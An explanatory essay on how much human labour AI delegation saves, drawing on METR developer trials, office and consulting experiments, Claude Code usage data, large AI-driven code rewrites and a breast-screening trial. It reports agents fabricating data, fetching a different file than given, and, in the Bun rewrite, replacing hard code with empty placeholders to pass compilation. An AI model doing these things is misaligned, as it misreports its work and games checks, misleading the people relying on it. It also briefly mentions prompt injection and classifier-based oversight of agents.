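A worker who delegates several steps together may not need to check each one. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who asks an AI to find the data, analyse it and draft a report, then checks only the report. Adding a step to such a chain makes failure more likely but doesn't add another check. If each of three steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 86% of the time, and the worker checks once instead of three times.

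Giving the AI a step can be worthwhile even if a person would do it better, because the person would first have to check the work so far. Small improvements in AI may therefore change nothing for a while, until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and several steps switch at once. Demirer and colleagues find a pattern consistent with this in data on business processes and occupations, where AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the neighbouring ones. When a chain gets longer, one check covers more steps, so supervision per step could shrink a great deal even if nobody becomes faster at checking.

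How busy workers are also depends on the number of tasks, which may change. The strong checker would need about 2.1 times as many tasks to put in the same effort as before. The weak checker spends no effort on these tasks, so only a different kind of work would fill the day.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue that automation takes tasks away from people (the displacement effect), while new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines bring labour back (the reinstatement effect). Checking AI output could count as one of these new tasks for as long as people are better at it.

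The new tasks don't necessarily arrive fast enough to make up for the ones lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why employment growth had slowed over the three decades before their study. They found that displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement and productivity growth had weakened. The study predates generative AI, so it can't show which effect is stronger now, but it does show that the balance between displacement and reinstatement can shift for decades.

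## Trials that time people working with and without AI

The most direct test of whether delegation saves labour is to time people on similar tasks with and without AI. If a coin flip decides which tasks they may use AI for, the two sets should be about equally hard on average, so a large difference in time is probably due to the AI. Asking people how much time they saved is easier but much less reliable, as an experiment with software developers showed in early 2025.

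### Sixteen developers in early 2025

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

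The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

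One possible reason for the mistake is that a task can take less effort without taking less time. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, though METR found the evidence unclear on whether they were trading speed for ease. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers try to reduce effort rather than time, so they could reasonably prefer a longer task that felt easier, though an employer who pays by the hour might not.

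### Where the time went

METR's researchers watched 143 hours of screen recordings and labelled what the developers were doing about every ten seconds. They then analysed the 74 tasks with reliable recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the AI (4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up its output (9%). They also spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle, with nothing happening on the screen.

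For the 119-minute task, those shares come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting. Together that is less than the 19 minutes the AI added, so reviewing and waiting alone don't explain the slowdown. The developers supervised the AI but still did a good deal of the work themselves.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

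These developers were also unusually hard for AI to help. They knew their projects well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

Inexperience with AI is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

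### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, after many open-source developers had moved to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects took part, and METR collected data on more than 800 tasks.

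| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 71 minutes |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 49 minutes |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 58 minutes |

METR reports the later results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. Some summaries have wrongly described them as slowdowns.

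Both of the later intervals include zero, so the measurements alone don't establish that AI saved time. But both exclude a slowdown as large as 19%, so the early-2025 figure, which people still cite, is a poor guide to how the later tools affected developers.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than these results suggest, because the people and tasks with most to gain from AI were often missing. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. The first trial had paid $150, so the lower rate probably discouraged some people too. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

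Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one task like the 20-hour one. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI would have saved about half the time, cutting the total from 38 hours to about 19.

The first trial had some of this problem too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. So the original 19% slowdown may also have come from tasks where AI had less to offer.

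In the second trial, when the coin flip ruled out AI, some developers also left tasks they had submitted unfinished, and one finished none of them. If developers tended to give up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, which would also make AI appear to save less time than it did.

Nobody can measure the missing tasks, but *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), makes a rough estimate from METR's published data. AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD estimates a saving of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the cases with larger savings.

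TFD uses assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, but it still relies on tasks that developers were willing to submit, so it can't capture a withheld task that AI would have cut from 20 hours to two. METR notes that selection seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the second trial probably missed the most active AI users, so it provides little evidence of how much time AI saves them.

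### Timing someone who runs several agents

Developers can time a coding task from start to finish when they write the code by hand, but this is harder when they brief an agent, work on something else while it runs and come back to review the result. Some of METR's participants found it difficult to report how long such tasks had taken.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes briefing it, the agent runs for 40 minutes, and the developer spends 15 minutes reviewing and fixing the result. A developer who briefs agents on three such tasks in a row can finish all three in 90 minutes, with 60 minutes of work and 30 minutes free. But if the developer logs each task from start to finish, the times are 60, 70 and 80 minutes, which add up to 210 minutes, more than the 180 the tasks would have taken by hand.

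METR's latest experiment avoids this problem by counting only active human time. It also gives everyone the same task, so nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

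Everyone in the pilot had AI, so it can't show how much time AI saves compared with working by hand. It also covered only one task, which is a narrow basis for any general claim. But it does suggest that the human time needed for a given result was still falling quickly in 2026. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller research updates, includes no newer trial with a group that worked without AI.

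### Delegating part of a task or all of it

METR's trials compared work with and without AI, and let people use it however they liked. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, looked at whether it matters how much of a task people hand over. They hired 48 workers through the freelancing site Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks. The tasks, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's web page, covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The workers could use any software, including AI, while a program recorded their mouse and keyboard actions and took screenshots.

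Workers who kept their usual way of working and used AI for parts of a task were 24.3% faster. Those who had AI automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they spent extra time checking and debugging.

The researchers also gave the same 16 tasks to agents working alone, using ChatGPT Agent, Manus and the open-source OpenHands. The agents were at least 88% faster than the average human worker but produced worse results. Some made up data to produce a plausible answer. Others couldn't read a file they had been given and fetched a different one. Checking for mistakes like these takes a long time, because an invented figure looks like any other until somebody traces it to its source.

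Such mistakes also limit how much labour the chains that Demirer and colleagues describe can save. If a mistake could be anywhere in the chain, the single check at the end can take longer than several small ones.

The direction of Wang and colleagues' results deserves more weight than the exact percentages. The workers chose how to use AI, so those who delegated the most may have differed from the others in skill or had harder tasks. AI featured in only about a quarter of the human activities, so each figure is based on few people. The agents also date from 2025, and more reliable ones would leave less to debug.

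Better agents may not save time if people don't know how to use them. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), robotics developers tried an agent at work on two days. It didn't help them complete more tasks or finish faster, and the paper names their inexperience with agents as a major factor. On the second day, the code written with AI came closer in quality to the code written without it, but mostly still didn't work as well. Trials of people new to a tool may therefore understate how much time it could save them later.

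### Speed and accuracy in an early trial

Measuring only time can also mislead when people accept wrong answers. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. This is an early result despite the publication date, since the experiment used GPT-4 and the working paper appeared in September 2023.

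One set of tasks involved inventing a product and planning how to sell it. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher in quality.

The other assignment was a business problem that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of them reached the right answer. In the two groups with AI, 60.0% and 70.6% did, so the share of wrong answers roughly doubled.

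Current models would probably solve that problem, and a task designed to make an AI fail can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary work. But the consultants could have solved it without AI, and many evidently didn't check GPT-4's output closely enough.

### Six months of office work

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Microsoft tracked office workers for months instead of timing single tasks. It covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and video meetings, and the firms agreed not to change who had it for six months. Microsoft's software recorded how workers spent their time in these programs, but not what they wrote.

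Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Giving workers Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, although many of them rarely used it. For those who used it in at least half the weeks, the estimated saving is 3.6 hours, or 31%. This estimate is calculated as if only regular users saved time, so it would be too high if occasional users did too.

There was also some evidence that regular users finished documents 5% to 25% faster. They spent as long in meetings as before.

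*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that people with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as colleagues without it, so they don't seem to have saved time by leaving more email unanswered. Nobody measured whether the replies were as good.

The saving didn't detectably change the mix of tasks. Workers spent slightly more time in Word and wrote slightly more documents, but both increases could be due to chance. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people did not take on new responsibilities. One reason may be that the typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. People can change how they handle email on their own, but they need their colleagues' cooperation to shorten a meeting or redivide a team's work.

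Regular users gained about four hours a week in longer stretches without email. The experiment can't show whether they worked harder in those hours, did the same work at a gentler pace or spent the time on something Microsoft's software didn't record. It is good evidence that AI reduced the time they spent on email, but it doesn't show that they worked fewer hours.

### From task times to total labour

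A randomised trial is the best way to learn how a particular AI tool changes the time particular people spend on a task they would have done anyway. It covers work the tool removes and work it turns into supervision for the same person, but it can easily miss work that moves to somebody else.

METR's first trial counted the time developers spent revising their code after a colleague had reviewed it, but not the colleague's own time. The revisions took about as long with AI as without it, so probably not much work had moved to reviewers. With agents, the burden on reviewers may be larger. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines of code written by 30%, but the firms did not complete significantly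 more pieces of work. Reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision, and reviews took longer. A trial that timed only the people writing the code would have recorded the gain in coding but not the extra time spent on reviews.

Surveying workers doesn't solve this problem either. The survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked engineers how much time their own AI tools had saved them, so it left out the time they spent on material their colleagues had produced with AI.

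Some of the work comes after the trial has ended. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with 59 computing students, those who used a coding agent were productive at first but understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend. This is the loss of awareness that Simkute and colleagues warned about. A trial that stops timing once the first version works includes the time saved but not the extra time needed later to extend the code.

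Using AI can lead people to do more work on a task, even one that looks fixed. Some of METR's later participants said AI changed how much documentation and how many tests they wrote. According to METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), developers in the first trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, and others may just have been a longer way to do the same thing. If the extra work was useful, comparing times alone understates what the developers gained from AI.

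AI also leads people to do tasks they would otherwise have left undone. Kwa gives examples from METR's staff, including making a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and completely reworking a project's statistics for one check. Kwa argues that the speedup on such tasks always overstates AI's value, because people wouldn't have thought them worth doing by hand.

This matters even more for total labour. For the task that needs two hours with AI and 20 without, AI removes 18 hours of work if the developer would otherwise have done it by hand, but adds two hours if nobody would have done it. A trial that timed the task both ways would measure a 90% saving in either case.

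## Usage records of coding agents and reports of large agent-run projects

Usage records come from ordinary work, so they avoid a problem with trials, where people have to pick tasks they are willing to do without AI. A company that makes a coding agent can count how often users let it act alone and how often they stop it. It can't easily tell how long they spend supervising or whether the finished code is right, so the records are better evidence of how people supervise than of how much labour they save by delegating.

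### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as changing a file. Users can switch to auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

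Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Similarly, an analyst might stop approving a market brief paragraph by paragraph and instead watch the AI draft it, interrupting when it opens the wrong company's filing.

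Even if this is right, supervision may not take less time. Most turns were too short for users to do much else, and half lasted under about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. The time a person spends on these long turns depends almost entirely on whether they stay and watch, which is also why METR's participants found it hard to time their work with agents.

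### Settings, harder tasks and people who leave

These figures could have other causes. Every user starts with manual approval switched on, so the use of auto-approve had room to rise. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences. A user who wanted auto-approve from the start but took a month to switch it on looks the same in the data as one who slowly learned to trust the agent.

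The change in settings could also explain the rise in interruptions, but experienced users have probably changed in some other way too. A move from 20% to 40% auto-approve raises interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns only if people interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approve on and 1% with it off. This assumes that both kinds of session have equally many turns, and that users behave the same way in each kind however experienced they are. A gap between 21% and 1% is possible, because a user who has to approve each action can refuse it instead of interrupting.

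Anthropic found that people interrupt the agent more often on complex tasks, and it says that experienced users may interrupt more partly because they give it harder work. The rise in interruptions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these users have become more watchful.

The rise in auto-approve use with experience may also partly reflect which people become heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study was published on 18 February 2026. Anybody who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day, which is unusual. Suppose 1,000 people sign up and 200 of them always use auto-approve. If all 200 become heavy users but only 300 of the others do, the share using auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anybody changing a setting. The real split is probably less extreme, but a milder version of this effect seems very likely,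 because people who distrust an agent have less reason to use it five times a day. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would separate this effect from changes in how individuals use the agent.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Claude itself classified the interruptions, so the percentages are rough. Many of the interruptions were supervision, but a higher interruption rate doesn't mean that users caught proportionally more errors.

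Heavy users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps, and some of them evidently still pay attention. Whether they pay enough attention is unknown. They left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the records don't show whether they had read the output and were satisfied or weren't watching.

### Fewer interventions and more questions

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise in interruptions among experienced users, because that finding compares people with different amounts of experience, while this one covers a single workforce over time as models and tools improved. If the agent needed less help and succeeded more often, some supervision was removed. But the success rate depends on Claude's classification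 of which tasks succeeded, and the staff of an AI company may be better than most people at using its agent.

Other software companies build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic estimates that people were involved in some way in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was. People seem to supervise each step of the bigger jobs less closely. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

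The agent also identifies some of the points where it needs a person's input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it, though it may not have stopped at the right moments. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In both cases, the person briefs the agent when it needs an answer rather than at the start of the task.

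### Approval fatigue and automatic screening

When an agent asks for approval before every action, people get tired of it and start clicking "yes" without reading. Suppose an agent asks 60 times an hour and each request takes ten seconds to read properly. That adds up to only ten minutes of reading, but the requests arrive a minute apart, so the user can't do much else in between. A user who clicks without reading saves most of the ten minutes but still can't leave the desk, and no longer catches the agent's mistakes.

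The software developer Simon Willison thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't lead to safe behaviour, a problem he calls "confirmation fatigue". Some developers skip approval altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that skipping all permission checks can have destructive results, and introduces a compromise. Before each action, a program called a classifier checks whether the action looks destructive, such as deleting files in bulk. This lets the user start a large task and walk away.

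With auto mode, people delegate part of the supervision as well as the task. In the figures Willison discusses, auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. That might be worse than a person who reads every request carefully, but it is far better than one who approves everything, and it takes none of the user's time. Willison agrees that auto mode improves on constant approval requests, but he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. In prompt injection, somebody hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read. Users couldn't learn much about this danger from a success rate measured on accidents, because an attacker can keep trying until an attempt works.

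People still have to decide what the classifier should block and find out what it misses, but one team can do this for every user of the product, much as a few hours of a technician's time cover thousands of lift rides.

The classifier replaces only one kind of check, though. It looks for actions that could do damage, and most wrong answers don't involve one. If an agent puts last year's revenue in a client's brief, it has only written an ordinary file, so the classifier should allow it. The user still has to verify the figure. Automatic screening therefore removes a lot of clicking, but not the slower work of checking results.

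Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still good where people have stopped reading the requests, but it would be more convincing with evidence that people who stopped approving actions now catch as many mistakes by other means.

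### Two large rewrites

Some of the largest reported savings come from software rewrites, in which engineers translate a working program from one programming language into another. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs, moved it from Zig to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises a similar project at GitHub, where Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub led the rewrite of the program that runs GitHub's Copilot agents.

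| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 535,000 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time taken | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| People | One engineer supervising | One engineer for about three weeks in total, plus teammates |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

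In the Bun project, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. When one copy wrote code, at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections.

Bun also had an unusually thorough set of automated tests, with about 60,000 tests making nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Rust version and the original. Sumner accepted the new code once it passed every test on all six versions of the supported operating systems, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

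That left one person with a great deal to supervise. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, which produced a written guide for the agents. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of the code. For example, the agents were getting code to compile by replacing the difficult parts with empty placeholders, and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

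He also read a lot of the code, but he couldn't have read a million new lines closely in the time. He did much of his checking by making sure the AI reviewers were catching mistakes. He was supervising AI supervisors, which let one person oversee far more code.

Some errors got past both the reviewers and the tests. Sumner lists 19 known cases in which something that used to work stopped working, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line had a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of released programs, so it worked during development but failed for users. The team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review after the 11 days, so that figure doesn't include all the work.

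GitHub's project relied more on human colleagues. The company advertised it as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls this true only in a narrow sense. Toub led the work, but teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect the program to other software. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the code arrived in 128 batches, with automated tests and human review. The batches averaged more than 6,000 lines each.

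Jovanović says no human read all 800,000 lines. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, whereas Toub spent three weeks. The saving therefore depended on using tests instead of reading every line. The published figures also count only the AI and Toub's own time, so they omit the hours his teammates spent reviewing.

### How much the rewrites prove

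The Bun estimate of three engineers working for a year comes to roughly 690 working days, and Sumner needed 11. Even if the estimate is five times too high and supervision really took three times the 11 days, delegation still removed about three quarters of the labour. These projects are good evidence that delegating a very large task can remove most of the work.

These reports are much weaker evidence about ordinary tasks. Companies publish their successes, and nobody knows how many similar projects other teams started and dropped. Both companies also had something to sell. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner discloses that he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model. GitHub used its own Copilot to rewrite Copilot.

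A rewrite is also close to an ideal task for an agent because, as Engineer's Codex points out, the old program acts as a specification that the new one can be checked against. Agents can still miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new product has no existing tests that define what it should do, so people have to work that out by trial and error. Most office work has this problem to some degree. For example, an analyst's market brief has no large set of automatic checks.

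The estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand are guesses by people who know the code well, and they could be too high or too low. Developers in METR's first trial also knew their code well, but they misjudged AI's effect on tasks they had just finished. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites by hand usually overrun because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one has to copy. A rewrite that engineers expect to take nine months can take more than two years.

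A bigger difficulty is that the engineers would probably never have done these rewrites by hand. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to do nothing and keep fixing Bun's bugs one at a time. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) likewise describes a rewrite that "wasn't affordable before agents". Compared with not doing the rewrites, both engineers took on an extra project. The Bun team may get some of that time back, since Rust rules out many of the memory errors they used to fix by hand, but neither account shows that anybody worked less.

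Engineer's Codex advises companies to spend the time saved on backlogs of small annoyances that nobody had time for. If an engineer can now settle 10 or 20 of these in a week instead of one, the backlog becomes worth clearing. This is advice rather than a measurement, but it describes how saved time gets filled with more work.

### Who reviews the extra code

Sumner designed the Bun process, watched it and had to deal with the results himself. In many projects, one person saves time by using AI and another has to review what they send. Open-source projects make this easy to study because their records are public. Contributors submit changes as pull requests, and a small group of experienced core developers decides which to accept.

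Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied how Microsoft's open-source projects changed after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The preview officially supported only some programming languages, so the researchers compared the change in projects that mainly used those languages with that in projects that used others. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in remote work, cancels out.

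Projects in the supported languages received more code, and most of the increase came from less experienced contributors. Those who had previously contributed least made 43.5% more commits (saved changes to the code) and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Pull requests needed 2.4% more revision before the projects accepted them. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer commits.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as experts shifting their effort from writing code to maintaining it. The direction is plausible, but extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole fall in commits. If a core developer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 10 reviewing it, reviewing 6.5% more takes about 40 extra minutes, while writing 19% less frees nearly four hours. The two would balance only if the developer had spent almost three times as long reviewing as writing, or if each review had become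 much harder. Commits also vary in size, so a 19% fall in their number may not mean 19% less work.

The study measures what changed where Copilot was available, but it can't identify which contributions people wrote with AI. It also covers the Copilot of 2021, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. Newer tools could shorten each review by producing cleaner code, or they could produce so much more code that reviewers fall behind. Chen and Stratton's evidence from firms that use coding agents suggests a heavier load for reviewers.

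Not all research on Copilot finds that it pulls experts away from coding. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hoffmann and others in which developers with access to Copilot shifted towards coding and away from managing their projects. Both results could be true, because a developer's own AI tool makes writing code quicker while other people's tools add to the code waiting for review. Which effect is larger depends on how many outside contributions a project attracts.

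Garousi (2026) argues more generally in *Human Oversight and Overload* that the effort of validating AI output moves elsewhere rather than disappearing, because people can review only so much. Seven of the article's eight sources are blog posts or similar pieces by practitioners, so it shows that engineers complain about reviewing but doesn't measure how much of it they do. The Bun port is a fair counterexample, since tests and AI reviewers did most of the checking.

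Open-source projects can't always copy that arrangement. In January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports overwhelmed them. Xu and colleagues describe these reports as taking up reviewers' attention without leading to useful findings. Senders could now produce a report with almost no effort, but someone at cURL still had to check whether the flaw was real. Even when a proposed change works, a core developer has to decide whether it belongs in the project, which can't be settled by a test suite.

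## Staffing counts in breast screening and driverless cars

Human work is easier to count in breast screening and taxi driving than in software. One scan or ride is much like the next, and people did the same job before AI, so nobody has to guess how long an unusual project would have taken by hand. In both services AI has greatly reduced the human work per scan or ride, although the published counts leave out some of the work that remains.

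### Two readers or one

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), a practice called double reading. If a scan is hard to judge, two radiologists review it in a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

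The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. On scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to read the scan without the marks first.

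Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report 61,248 readings for 53,043 women in the AI group and 109,692 readings for 52,872 women in the other. The totals come from the trial, and the rows above them are estimates from its other counts, so they don't add up exactly:

| Readings per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard double reading |
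|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second reading | 79 | 1,000 |
| Readings at consensus meetings | 76 | 74 |
| Total | 1,155 | 2,075 |

Readings fell by 44%, and the results were at least as good. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. Both groups had almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765), or women recalled who turned out not to have cancer.

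Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, because some small cancers would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers is a better test. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It narrowly did so, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

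The MASAI trial is the best evidence so far that delegating to AI can remove labour outright. The trial eliminated the second readings, and radiologists didn't spend the saved time checking the AI's scores. The remaining radiologist still read each scan, much as before.

Keeping that radiologist also limited the reduction in work, because readings can't fall by much more than half while a person looks at every scan. In the trial's first 80,000 women, about three quarters of scans in the AI group scored 7 or lower. Radiologists found six cancers among these 30,464 scans, or one for every 5,000. If the AI had cleared these scans alone, readings would have fallen to roughly 400 per 1,000 women. Without those six cancers, radiologists would still have found 238 in the AI group, compared with 203 under double reading.

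Lång and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a radiologist in charge. First, it meets existing medical and legal requirements, whereas the legal position of an AI that reads scans alone is uncertain. Second, radiologists prevent false alarms. They were told to recall women whose scans the AI put in the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false positives, and they recalled only 39% of those women. The second reason is a good one for high-scoring scans but a weak one for low-scoring scans, which the AI didn't flag.

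### What the count of readings leaves out

Nobody timed the readings, so Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, or one every 72 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 women take about 41 hours with double reading and 23 hours with AI. The saving would disappear only if each reading took 80% longer with AI. That seems unlikely, since *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a study in which readers took 146 seconds per case without AI and 149 with it.

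The count includes readings at consensus meetings, but not the time it takes radiologists to meet and discuss the scan. Leaving that time out hardly affects the comparison, because there were 38 meetings per 1,000 women with AI and 37 without.

It also omits the tests that follow a recall. The AI group had 83 more recalls, about 1.5 per 1,000 women. If each took two hours of a radiologist's time, the extra recalls would use up three of the 18 hours saved per 1,000 women. Nearly all of them turned out to be cancers, so this is work that a screening programme is meant to do.

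Monitoring the AI could matter more. Lång and colleagues say that any hospital using such a system needs a way to track the system's performance, which can change with software updates. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would save about 1,840 hours of reading, roughly a year's work for one full-time radiologist. One full-time specialist monitoring the AI would cancel that saving in hours, but the AI would still help a hospital that can't find enough radiologists. Larger programmes could spread the monitoring hours over more scans.

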